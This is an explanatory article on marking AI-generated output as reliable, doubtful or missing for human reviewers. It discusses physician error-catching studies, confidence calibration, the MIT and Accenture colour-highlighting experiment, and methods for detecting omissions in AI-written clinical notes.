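# Marking AI Output as Reliable, Doubtful or Missing for Human Reviewers

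## What reviewers miss and what a reliability mark can tell them

A reliability mark is a visible signal, such as a colour, score, phrase or label, that shows how likely a piece of AI output is to be right. It is for the reviewer, the person who checks the output before anyone uses it, such as a doctor with a drafted letter or a programmer with generated code. A mark that means "check this" is called a flag. Marks are meant to help reviewers catch more errors, so it helps to know first how well people check unmarked output.

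### Checking without marks

Physicians did not catch errors in AI drafts very well in a simulation that Joshua Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth answered a message about a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a diabetes complication that needs urgent treatment, with generic remarks about stomach viruses.

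PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and that physicians missed two-thirds of the errors on average. One physician caught all four, and only five caught the ketoacidosis error.

Between 35 and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed the error in each draft, so at least a fifth edited the draft but left the error in. Still, 18 of the 20 physicians said they trusted the tool's performance, and 15 thought the drafts were safe to use.

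In *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani draw on older human-factors research to explain the misses. One possible explanation is automation complacency, in which people watch a system less closely the more reliable it has been. Reviewing 18 drafts, 14 of them good, seems likely to encourage this. The study is small, though, and every physician worked from drafts, so it doesn't show how many mistakes they would have made writing from scratch.

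In real clinics, doctors can also discard a draft. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, ran an AI error checker over 1,570 drafted replies from Stanford Health Care, of which clinicians had used only 132. The checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft, so the clinicians were choosing sensibly. But subtle clinical errors, such as a missed need to escalate care or missing advice on when to seek more help, were slightly more common in the drafts they kept. That last finding is shaky because the used drafts contained only 36 errors in all, and one or two of them could account for the difference of about one percentage point.

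Outside medicine, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who always do, and 24% said they rarely or never check. Those who check mostly do so because they know AI makes mistakes, are using the output for work, or don't want to look foolish. Those who skip checking use AI for trivial things, have come to trust it, or don't want to lose the time it saves them ("I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step"). A quarter of the 890 compare the answer with other sources, usually through a search engine. A few ask a second AI tool or a human expert.

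The worrying group is the 11% who check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. An error that reads smoothly and fits their expectations never triggers the check, a concern Kelley and colleagues also raise. Respondents who found the general warning "AI can make mistakes" helpful outnumbered those who didn't by only 1.5 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for "Verify the results". Several wanted something more specific than either warning. One asked, "What categories are more reliable?", which is close to asking for reliability marks.

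Professionals report similar habits. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports on 56 staff at a Romanian hospital who used AI for clinical documents at least weekly. They said they verified an average of 70% of outputs line by line, and those who trusted the tools more tended to verify less (a modest correlation of −0.31). Thirty-six had encountered an error that could have affected a patient's care. These findings are self-reported, and people probably overstate how carefully they check.

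### Three categories and two kinds of gap

Biro and Ratwani suggest that developers highlight the critical parts of a draft, such as medicine names, so that doctors verify them. Highlighting would have drawn attention to the misspelt medicine. It would have done little for the child with ketoacidosis, because that draft left out a warning, and highlighting can only mark text that is present.

A fuller scheme has three categories: reliable content, which is probably right and which the reviewer can accept; content that needs checking; and missing content, which should be in the output but isn't. Researchers from MIT and Accenture have tested a version with a colour for each category.

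The missing category covers two different situations. An omission is content that the source or the request contains and the output leaves out. A missing input is information that the output needs and that no available source contains. An invented example shows the difference. A patient writes that she has had a dry cough since she started her new blood pressure tablets. She asks whether to stop them, and whether she has to fast before Thursday's blood test. The AI drafts three sentences in reply, and a careful person marks them up:

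| Part of the reply | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You started ramipril 5 mg on 12 October." | Reliable | Drug, dose and date match the clinic's record |
| "A dry cough is a known side effect." | Reliable | Standard references agree |
| "It normally clears up within a week if you keep taking the tablets." | Needs checking | No source supports it, and the cough often lasts as long as the treatment |
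| Whether to fast before the test | Missing (omission) | She asked, and the record holds the instructions |
| Her blood pressure since 12 October | Missing (missing input) | The choice of a new medicine depends on it, and nobody has taken a reading |

The reviewer can fix the omission in a minute by checking the record. The missing blood pressure isn't in the record, so someone has to ask the patient or measure it. "Reliable" means only "probably right". If the clinic entered the wrong dose, the first sentence is false even though it matches the record.

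Omissions are common. In another study by Biro's group, two digital scribes (software that listens to a consultation and writes the note) produced 44 draft notes, of which 31 contained errors, and omissions were the most frequent kind. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that physicians in the portal simulation caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, a quarter to a third of each. That comparison is based on only four faulty drafts, and rates elsewhere vary widely with the task. In one review study, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, while individual radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of missing words that could be inferred from the rest of the report. Omissions are a more basic problem for automated checkers, which can look up support for a sentence in the draft but have no sentence to check when something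 is missing.

### Where a confidence estimate comes from

Software that marks thousands of drafts needs an estimate of how likely each piece is to be correct. That estimate, called "confidence" here, usually comes from one of four sources.

The model's word probabilities are the most direct signal of reliability. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and chooses one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives a score for the whole passage, so 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give about 0.4. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, point out that longer passages score lower because more probabilities are multiplied, and that models also tend to give high probabilities to wrong answers. Providers of the leading commercial models often don't release these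 probabilities.

One can also ask the model to write its confidence as a number next to its answer. This works with any model, but the number can be badly inflated. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested a small open model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, which stated an average confidence of 98.8% on school maths problems and got 65% of them right. That model is old, but newer ones still have trouble when they work as agents, taking many steps with tools. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, followed four models over runs of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

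Another way to gauge reliability is to ask the model the same question five times and compare the answers. This requires neither access to the model's internals nor the model's assessment of its own answer. Five identical dates suggest that the model has some basis for its answer, while four different dates among the five suggest a guess. The method takes five runs instead of one, and it fails when the model repeats the same wrong answer every time.

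These three all rely on the model itself, while comparison with a source relies on evidence. In the system that *RH-RAG* (2026) describes, one model splits each section of a text into single factual claims, a search step retrieves the passages closest to each claim, and a second model labels the claim supported, unsupported or contradicted. The section's score is the share of its claims that are supported. This score does not measure how sure the model is. A model may confidently add a false fact, or a true one that the document never mentions, so *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) treats confidence as a weak proxy for grounding in a source.

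A comparison that checks only the claims in a text can give a perfect score to a text that leaves out most of the facts. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) therefore adds a second measure, the share of the relevant facts that the text correctly states. This measure requires a complete list of those facts, which few real documents come with.

Missing inputs are even harder to notice. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a patient who reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. The model diagnoses appendicitis with a confidence of 98. The patient then mentions watery diarrhoea, and the model switches to a urinary tract infection with a confidence of 95. The first diagnosis fitted everything the patient had said, but the patient had not said enough. Ren and colleagues tested 27 confidence methods, all based on word probabilities, repeated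 answers or self-assessment, using from 1% to 100% of the information in each case. The results were unstable across three medical datasets. Their own method, which did better than all 27, retrieves the typical symptoms of the proposed diagnosis and counts which of them the patient has confirmed, contradicted or not mentioned. The score falls if the patient has not mentioned an important symptom.

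### Flag recall, flag precision and calibration

Suppose a report has 100 sentences, 10 of which are wrong, and a system flags 12 sentences, 6 of which are wrong. Flag recall is the share of errors that are flagged, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The other four errors have no flag. Flag precision is the share of flags that mark errors, here 6 out of 12, or 50%. If the designer lowers the threshold so that the system flags 40 sentences, including 9 of the errors, recall rises to 90%, but precision drops to 22.5% and the reviewer has 31 false alarms to check.

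Chen and colleagues compared their checker's error labels with a physician's on 100 of the Stanford drafts. The physician assigned 102 labels and the checker assigned 134, of which 59 matched the physician's. The checker therefore had a recall of 58% and a precision of 44%, and a reviewer who relied on it would have had no warning of 43 of the errors the physician labelled.

Calibration concerns confidence as a number. If a system puts 80% on each of ten statements and eight are right, it is calibrated. If only six are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, write this calibration gap as

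G = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

where pᵢ is the stated probability for answer i and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A positive G means overconfidence. They tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Five of the fifteen scored worse, on a measure that penalises the squared distance between p and y, than someone who guesses at random and honestly states 25%.

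Calibration also depends heavily on the task. In a question-answering test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, a model from the summer of 2026, stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a gap of 0.1 percentage points between the same model's stated confidence and its accuracy at telling real portraits from AI-generated ones. Reviewers therefore can't assume that a "90% sure" label validated on one kind of work will be accurate on another.

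People often confuse calibration with whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. If 80% of a report's sentences are right and every sentence is marked 80%, the marks are perfectly calibrated but don't show the reviewer where to look. Scores can also be poorly calibrated but still tend to be higher for right answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its chances of solving open problems in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, its forecasts averaged 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3%. Yet in a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time. The model made these forecasts before any attempt, so they differ somewhat from confidence in a finished answer, but the lesson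 carries over. Scores like these would mislead reviewers if shown as percentages, but they are still useful for deciding what to check first.

### Attention, editing, detection and final accuracy

Experiments on marks measure different outcomes that have similar-sounding names. Attention is where reviewers look and for how long. Editing is whether they change the text. Error detection is whether they find the errors, and final accuracy is how correct the finished text is, including any mistakes the reviewer introduced.

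Reviewers can edit more drafts or spot more errors without making the final text more accurate. The physicians in Biro's study edited many faulty drafts without fixing the fault. A reviewer can also replace one wrong dose with another, or respond to a false alarm and make a correct sentence wrong. Chen and colleagues' figure of 0.27 errors per used draft does not measure final accuracy either, because it counts errors in the AI's draft, not in the reply the clinician sent.

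The gap between attention and detection is the easiest to miss, and a little arithmetic makes it visible. Let r be flag recall, a the share of flagged errors that the reviewer catches, and b the share of unflagged errors that the reviewer catches. The share of all errors caught is then

D = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose reviewers without marks catch a third of errors, roughly the rate in the simulation. With flags that have a recall of 60%, they catch half of the flagged errors. If they read the rest of the text as carefully as before, b, the share of unflagged errors they catch, stays at a third, and D, the share of all errors they catch, rises to 43%. If they take the absence of a flag to mean the text is correct, and b falls to 10%, D is 34%, almost the same as without flags. An experiment that counted only the flagged errors would show the same rise in both cases, from 33% to 50%.

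## Three colours for likely correct, suspect and missing text: the MIT and Accenture experiment

Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested a three-category scheme on professionals doing work close to their normal job. Renée Richardson Gosline, a behavioural scientist at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and six co-authors reported the experiment in *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2024). The participants were business researchers at Accenture. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) gives their number as 140. Each had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. They received ChatGPT drafts and the prompts used to produce them, and could use as much or as little of the drafts as they liked. They could also look up and cite any source.

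The article is a short piece for managers, with no tables or margins of error. Four of its seven authors worked at Accenture, including Chakraborty, the firm's chief responsible AI officer. The results may still be right, but the article leaves out much of what an outsider would need to check them.

### What the colours meant

Purple marked text that was likely correct, meaning that it matched terms in the prompt, internal databases or public sources. Orange marked statements that might be untrue and that the reader should consider removing or replacing. Blue marked content that was in the prompt but missing from the draft, and this content was listed below the draft. All other text was left unmarked.

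Suppose a prompt asks for a retailer's founding date, chief executive, latest revenue and main competitors. The draft gives the first three, but no source supports the revenue figure. The date and the chief executive's name would be purple, the revenue would be orange, and "main competitors" would appear in blue below the text.

The purple mark was weaker evidence of accuracy than "likely correct" suggests, because it was based on matching terms rather than facts. The sentence "Firm A bought firm B in 2019" contains all the right terms even if B bought A. The blue mark covered only information the prompt had asked for, so a draft could leave out a pending lawsuit without getting a mark if the prompt didn't ask about it. Blue also didn't distinguish information the draft had omitted from information that wasn't available, so the entry for a figure nobody has published would look the same as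 one for a figure that takes a minute to look up.

It is not quite clear how much of the tool existed. The article's introduction describes it as the work of Accenture's Dock innovation centre, but participants were told that the marks came from a hypothetical tool the firm might develop. Ideally, software would compare every output with a fixed "source of truth". For the experiment, the team combined algorithms with human judgement. The article doesn't give the share of each or the accuracy of the marks, so flag recall and flag precision are unknown.

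The experiment shows how people respond to marks that humans helped to place. If someone copies the design with fully automatic marks, it can produce many false alarms, as Chen and colleagues' checker did, and reviewers could then start to ignore the orange marks.

### Errors and omissions found

The team randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. One saw all three colours, one saw only orange and blue, and one saw plain drafts. Their results for omissions and time were:

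| Marks shown | Omissions found | Extra time, Task 1 | Extra time, Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Orange and blue | 54% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Purple, orange and blue | 48% | 43% | 61% |

For wrong statements, the article reports only that people without marks missed 31% more errors than people with marks in Task 1, and 10% more in Task 2. It doesn't report what share of errors either group missed, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. If the figures are relative, as the wording suggests, the marks cut missed errors by about 24% in Task 1 and 9% in Task 2. If reviewers with marks missed 40% of errors in Task 1, those without marks would have missed 52%, and the marks would be a useful gain. If reviewers with marks missed only 10%, those without would have missed 13%, a difference too small for most firms to build a tool for.

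The benefit may have shrunk so much between the tasks because the second company was easier to research, or because people in the unmarked group had learned what to look for. Gosline later told UNSW BusinessThink, in *In praise of friction*, that people get used to warnings quickly, which would also explain the drop. Two tasks aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but a tool that people use every day needs a lasting benefit.

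The marks had a much larger effect on omissions. Reviewers with marks found about three times as many as reviewers without them, which is unsurprising because the blue list showed them what was missing. Oddly, they still missed about half of the omissions. Perhaps they decided that some items on the list didn't belong in an executive summary. They were free to do so, and the article doesn't define what counted as detecting an omission. Or perhaps the list was incomplete.

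By the formula from the previous section, if the blue list contained every omission, the orange-and-blue group acted on 54% of its entries. If the list contained only 60% of the omissions, and people found the others at the unmarked rate of 17%, they acted on 79% of the entries. The designer should work on getting people to use the list in the first case and on making it more complete in the second.

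The article credits the marks with better accuracy, but it reports only what people caught, so the final accuracy of the summaries is unknown.

### What the "likely correct" colour added

A mark for reliable text ought to save time, since the reviewer can skim whatever carries it. In this experiment the group that saw purple was the slow one. If the unmarked group needed an hour per summary, the three-colour group needed about 26 minutes more for Task 1 and 37 minutes more for Task 2. (The article gives only percentages. It does say that such a summary typically takes one to two hours without AI.)

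Despite the extra time, the three-colour group found slightly fewer omissions, 48% against 54%, but the gap is too small to show that purple did harm. Equal groups would have had about 47 people each. If each person had one omission to find, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two such groups by about ten percentage points. With several omissions per person, the effect of chance would be somewhat smaller. For wrong statements, the article gives only a combined figure for both marked groups, so people outside the team can't tell whether purple helped there.

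The article doesn't explain the delay. Purple may have covered a lot of each draft, since a company profile repeats terms from the prompt, and orange stands out less on a page that is mostly coloured. The participants were professional researchers who had to reference their sources, so they may have looked up the purple statements anyway. If so, the colour gave them more to interpret without reducing what they had to check.

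The claim that two colours added no time is also uncertain. The difference from the unmarked group was "not significant", meaning it was within the range of chance. With groups this small and a task that takes an hour or two, a real slowdown of ten or fifteen percent could easily go unnoticed. The team compared each marked group with the unmarked one but reported no direct comparison of three colours with two. It also didn't say how it measured working time within a 70-hour window.

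Still, an independent experiment at Microsoft Research supports the same conclusion. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 online workers to choose the SUV in each pair with more cargo space for its length. An AI search tool built on GPT-3 supplied the measurements. One group saw plain answers. A second saw measurements marked in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw all the other measurements marked in green.

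The tool was reliable on the first two pairs. On the third, the researchers made its answer to the first query often wrong, and the coloured versions marked that answer in red. On this pair, 26% of the people with plain answers chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red and 58% of those who saw red and green. The five-point gap between the coloured versions could easily be due to chance. On the first two pairs, people with both colours were significantly slower than people with none, but people with red alone were not. On the third pair, both coloured groups slowed down, which is desirable when there are errors to catch.

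In both experiments, participants took longer when the reassuring colour was shown, with no clear gain in accuracy. Neither team reports a direct test of that colour's effect on time, and the Microsoft participants were checking a few numbers rather than a page of prose. Still, designers who want to add a "likely correct" colour should have to show that it helps, and the evidence so far is more against it than for it.

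One good argument for keeping purple is that it separates statements the tool has matched to a source from statements it could not classify. With only orange and blue, both appear as plain text. With purple, a plain sentence in a mostly purple paragraph shows reviewers that the tool found no support for it, which should help most with errors that the tool fails to flag. Marking the unclassified text and leaving the matched text plain would carry the same information, with less colour if most of the draft matches, but the experiment did not test this design.

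### Copying, awareness and trust

Text-similarity software scored the final summaries as 60% to 80% identical to the ChatGPT drafts. The team takes this as a sign of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. In the UNSW interview, Gosline said that people can't undo the effect of having seen the AI's version.

Anchoring is plausible, but similarity to the draft is weak evidence for it. If the only errors in a 500-word draft are five wrong figures, someone who corrects them all has done the job perfectly and changed 1% of the words. High similarity is worrying only if the copied text contains errors or leaves out things that a person starting afresh would have included. The study had no group that wrote without a draft, and the article doesn't report similarity by colour scheme or relate it to the errors that remained.

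A follow-up survey asked participants whether they were "more aware of the types of errors to look for". All three groups gave nearly the same answers, even though participants who saw marked text had caught more errors. The article cites this as a reason to worry about overconfidence. Chakraborty goes further, writing that participants "continued to overestimate their ability" to identify errors.

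The survey item doesn't support that conclusion. Measuring overconfidence requires asking people how many errors they think they caught and comparing their answers with the number they did catch, and the article reports no such question. Equal answers may mean only that the marks didn't teach people a general skill for finding errors. Someone who fixes a revenue figure because it is orange improves the summary without learning to spot the next bad figure alone. If so, the benefit would disappear once the marks were removed, and a firm shouldn't treat a period of working with them as training.

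Trust in AI tools and willingness to use them didn't differ significantly between the groups either, but a much larger experiment did find an effect on trust. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) showed AI-generated search answers to 4,927 people representative of US adults. Some answers had orange highlighting on low-confidence text only, and others had both orange and green. Highlighting made people less willing to trust and share the answer, whether it showed high or low confidence. Haiwen Li was also one of Gosline's co-authors, and Accenture helped to fund Li and Aral's work.

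These people rated answers and didn't hunt for errors, so their lower trust may or may not have been justified. The Accenture groups may have been too small to show a modest drop. Li and Aral's result matters for the three-colour scheme because green did not make people more comfortable with the text, even though designers expect it to.

### Beneficial friction, or knowing where to look

Gosline attributes the results to "beneficial friction", which MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* defines as "cognitive and procedural speed bumps" that designers put into a workflow so that people use generative AI more responsibly. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) traces the idea, which predates the experiment, to Gosline's 2022 Harvard Business Review article about AI in customer service. In that article, she argued that companies should remove bad friction, such as a contract that is easy to enter and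 hard to leave, and add good friction that helps people make real choices, such as asking for consent instead of assuming it.

The account draws on Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Gosline told Stackpole, in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, that AI turns slow work such as writing and editing into fast, intuitive work, which lets errors through. A coloured passage interrupts the reader and triggers deliberate thinking, which helps the reader notice more mistakes.

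A simpler explanation is that the marks show people where to look. An orange sentence and a blue list give a reviewer information that a plain draft lacks, and the reviewer can use it without changing their thinking style. In its summary of the article, the publisher similarly says that the labels "direct users' attention" to content that deserves a closer look.

The explanations overlap, since any mark that points at a sentence also interrupts the reading, but they imply different products. If the interruption helps, a firm can add a delay or a pop-up without paying to find out which sentences are wrong. If the information helps, the firm should spend the money on improving flag recall and precision, and a delay just wastes time. UNSW BusinessThink describes what seems to be this study as one with "small delays or prompts encouraging review", which makes it sound like a test of interruption,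 but the Accenture staff got colours with specific meanings.

The time data fit the simpler explanation better. If slowing down improves checking, the slowest group should have done best. The three-colour group spent far longer than the others but found no more omissions than the two-colour group, which had no significant slowdown. The lack of a significant slowdown also makes "speed bump" an odd description of the two-colour highlighting. Gosline answers that friction has a "Goldilocks zone", neither too much nor too little. That could be true, but without a way to measure the right amount beforehand, it fits any pattern of results.

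The omissions support the same conclusion. Careful reading of a draft does little to reveal what is missing from it. A reviewer has to compare the draft with the prompt, and the blue list gave them the result of that comparison.

In the Microsoft study, Spatharioti and colleagues logged what people did. Some participants asked the tool for the whole comparison in their first query and so could have stopped there. In the groups with colours, 5 of 24 such people asked a meaningful follow-up question on the second pair of cars, where the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third pair, where it was likely to be wrong and marked red. In the group without colours, 2 of 19 did so on each pair. The colours may have made people a little more careful in general, but most of the extra checking happened on the third pair.

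Experiments that add effort without showing people where the errors are have had weaker results. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences Through Frictions*, Collins and colleagues (2024) made a model's answers harder to reach on some topics of a quiz. People clicked through to those answers less often, and their accuracy on those topics hardly changed. Their clicking also changed on topics without added friction, so a hurdle in one part of a system can have side effects on how people use the rest of it.

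Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared several kinds of friction directly. Four hundred people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They answered first on their own, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers had chosen advice that was often wrong. A control group got the advice alone. Others got it with a general reminder to verify it, with highlights on words the model had given a low probability, or with the final answer removed, so that they saw only the reasoning and had to work out the answer themselves.

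Withholding the answer took the most time, nearly doubling the relative time spent on the advice in the jar task. On the logic questions, it helped people resist bad advice. They kept their own answer 63% of the time when the advice was wrong, compared with 44% in the control group. But they also seemed to follow good advice less often (58% against 66%, a difference that could be chance). Highlighting showed much the same pattern. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice on the logic questions, and it took hardly any extra time, but nothing improved that balance in the jar task.

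More effort did not reliably improve judgement. The reminder still gives some support to Gosline's account, because it helped on one of the two tasks without indicating where the errors were. The highlights marked words where the model's uncertainty was high. In a logical argument, those words may have little to do with the faulty step, in which case highlighting them would not help reviewers find it.

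In Gosline's defence, she recommends "targeted" friction, which could mean directing reviewers to particular places in the text. On that reading, the two explanations are nearly the same. But then the targeting needs testing, and designers learn little about how to do it from the word "friction".

The Accenture experiment directly tested whether colours make people read more deliberately in general or only show them where to look. The team planted errors in the drafts and left them unmarked. If colours make people read more deliberately, participants who saw marks should have caught more of these errors than those who didn't. Otherwise, they should have caught about the same number, or fewer if they assumed plain text was safe, which is a risk whenever errors are left unmarked. Comparing the groups that saw marks would also have shown whether purple makes an unflagged error easier to see.

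The article mentions the planted errors but gives no separate result for them. Two years later, no working paper with the figures seems to have appeared, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment at another firm or with a fully automatic tool marking the text.

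## Detecting omissions in AI-written clinical notes

In the Accenture experiment, the blue list of missing content made the largest difference, but people helped compile it. Software that checks thousands of documents has to compile such a list alone. This is harder than flagging doubtful sentences because there is no text to mark when something is omitted. The software has to work out what the document should contain, then search the whole document to confirm what is missing.

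According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, three published audits of notes by AI scribes found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. The usual automated check is an "LLM judge", a second language model that reads the consultation transcript and the note and reports problems. The paper, by Sebastian Fox and colleagues at Composo, a company that sells AI evaluation tools, tests whether such judges notice omissions.

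### Models overlook deleted lines

Language models can miss gaps even in texts much simpler than clinical notes. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked for the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. A simple program that compares the two versions would get everything right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100 on the F1 score, which combines the share of missing lines that the model listed with the share of listed lines that were missing. No model scored above 40 on code changes.

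The researchers also tested three of the models by inserting lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting text. These three scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the pieces of its input, because a deleted line isn't there to be weighed. When they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3. This fits their explanation, but the placeholder also showed how many lines were missing and where, which would help a human reader too. The placeholder can't be used as a fix, because anyone able to insert it would already know where the omission was.

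All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher. But even a perfect score would not show that a model can check a clinical note, because Fu and colleagues tested only literal deletions, with the complete text alongside. A clinical note rewords what the doctor and patient said and leaves much of it out on purpose, so the checker has to distinguish harmful omissions from sensible ones.

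### Notes with a known omission

To test a judge on omissions, researchers need notes in which they know a fact is missing. Notes that clinicians wrote for the same consultations can't serve as an answer key, because they don't reliably match the transcripts. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two collections and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The auditor was a language model applying a strict standard, and one collection consists of deliberately terse summaries, so the clinicians weren't necessarily careless.

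The team worked from the transcripts instead, all of them from simulated or scripted consultations. A model listed the facts in each transcript, other models audited the list, and the team used it to correct the clinician's note. They then made copies of the corrected notes, each with one fact removed, added or altered. This produced 500 pairs of corrected and flawed notes. In 298 pairs the flawed note omits a fact, and in 202 it adds or alters one. The main results use 495 pairs.

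Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the note. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed a check by other models. The benchmark therefore also includes notes that still contain part of the fact or a full second statement of it.

The study's main measure is paired discrimination. The judge scores both notes in a pair without knowing which is which, and the measure is

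PD = P(flawed note scores lower) + ½ P(both score the same)

If the flawed note scores lower in 40 of 100 pairs and the scores tie in another 50, paired discrimination is 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65, since a tie counts as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.5. Paired discrimination is an upper limit on a judge's usefulness, because in a clinic there is no complete version of the note to compare with. The team therefore also measured how often each judge flags a single note when a fact is missing, and how often it flags a complete note, which is the false-alarm rate.

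Eight judges were built to cover every combination of three choices. Each judge checked either only that the transcript supports the note, or also that the note is complete. It either answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten. It was asked either once, or eight times with the answers combined.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | PD, added or altered facts | PD, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
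|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
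| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design did well on added or altered facts (0.79 to 0.94) and poorly on omissions (0.50 to 0.63). As expected, judges told to check only whether a note's statements were supported missed omissions, but an explicit instruction to check completeness helped worryingly little. With that instruction and a yes/no answer, the judge flagged 40% of the notes with an omission but also 32% of the complete ones, so a reviewer would soon learn to ignore its flags.

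Rewording the prompt did little better. The prompt for Composo's own production judge contained the line "omissions are NOT errors", and deleting it didn't help. The judge flagged 13% of flawed notes with the line deleted and 26% with an instruction to report omissions in its place, but every version also flagged 12% of complete notes.

These figures come from one GPT-family model that was not allowed to reason before answering, which the team chose to match the budgets of real deployments. On a subset of the pairs, a large reasoning budget raised one judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. A Gemini model given one of the same prompts flagged about 20% of the notes that had an omission, with a false-alarm rate between 1% and 4%. "No better than chance" therefore describes low-budget judges more than judges in general, but the difference between omissions and other errors remained in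 both tests.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

Fox and colleagues' repair replaces the open question "is anything missing?" with many small questions that have something to point at. Suppose a patient mentions an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin and the AI-written note leaves it out. The full version of their pipeline works like this:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation. One of them is the clindamycin allergy. The model doesn't see the note, so the note's gaps can't influence the list.
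2. Another step removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. The allergy is critical.
3. A model checks each fact against the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent. A further step takes a second look at the facts marked absent.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent, and names the fact.

The rule in step 4 matters because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average coverage score, which a more conventional design would use. Complete notes averaged 95.3% coverage, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. In a test subset, the rule caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, while a cut-off on the average caught 7.6%, using the same answers and with the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

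Checking each fact separately also improves omission detection more than supplying the list alone. When the team gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler two-step version of the pipeline, with a separate answer for each fact, reached 0.79.

The other successful method came from an automatic optimiser, software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. Its best prompt told the model to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The prompt was useless until the model had a large reasoning budget, which gave it room to carry out the instruction in a single call. The team flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs.

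| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| PD, added or altered facts | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer gets | The missing fact, its grade and a quotation from the transcript | A score below 10 |

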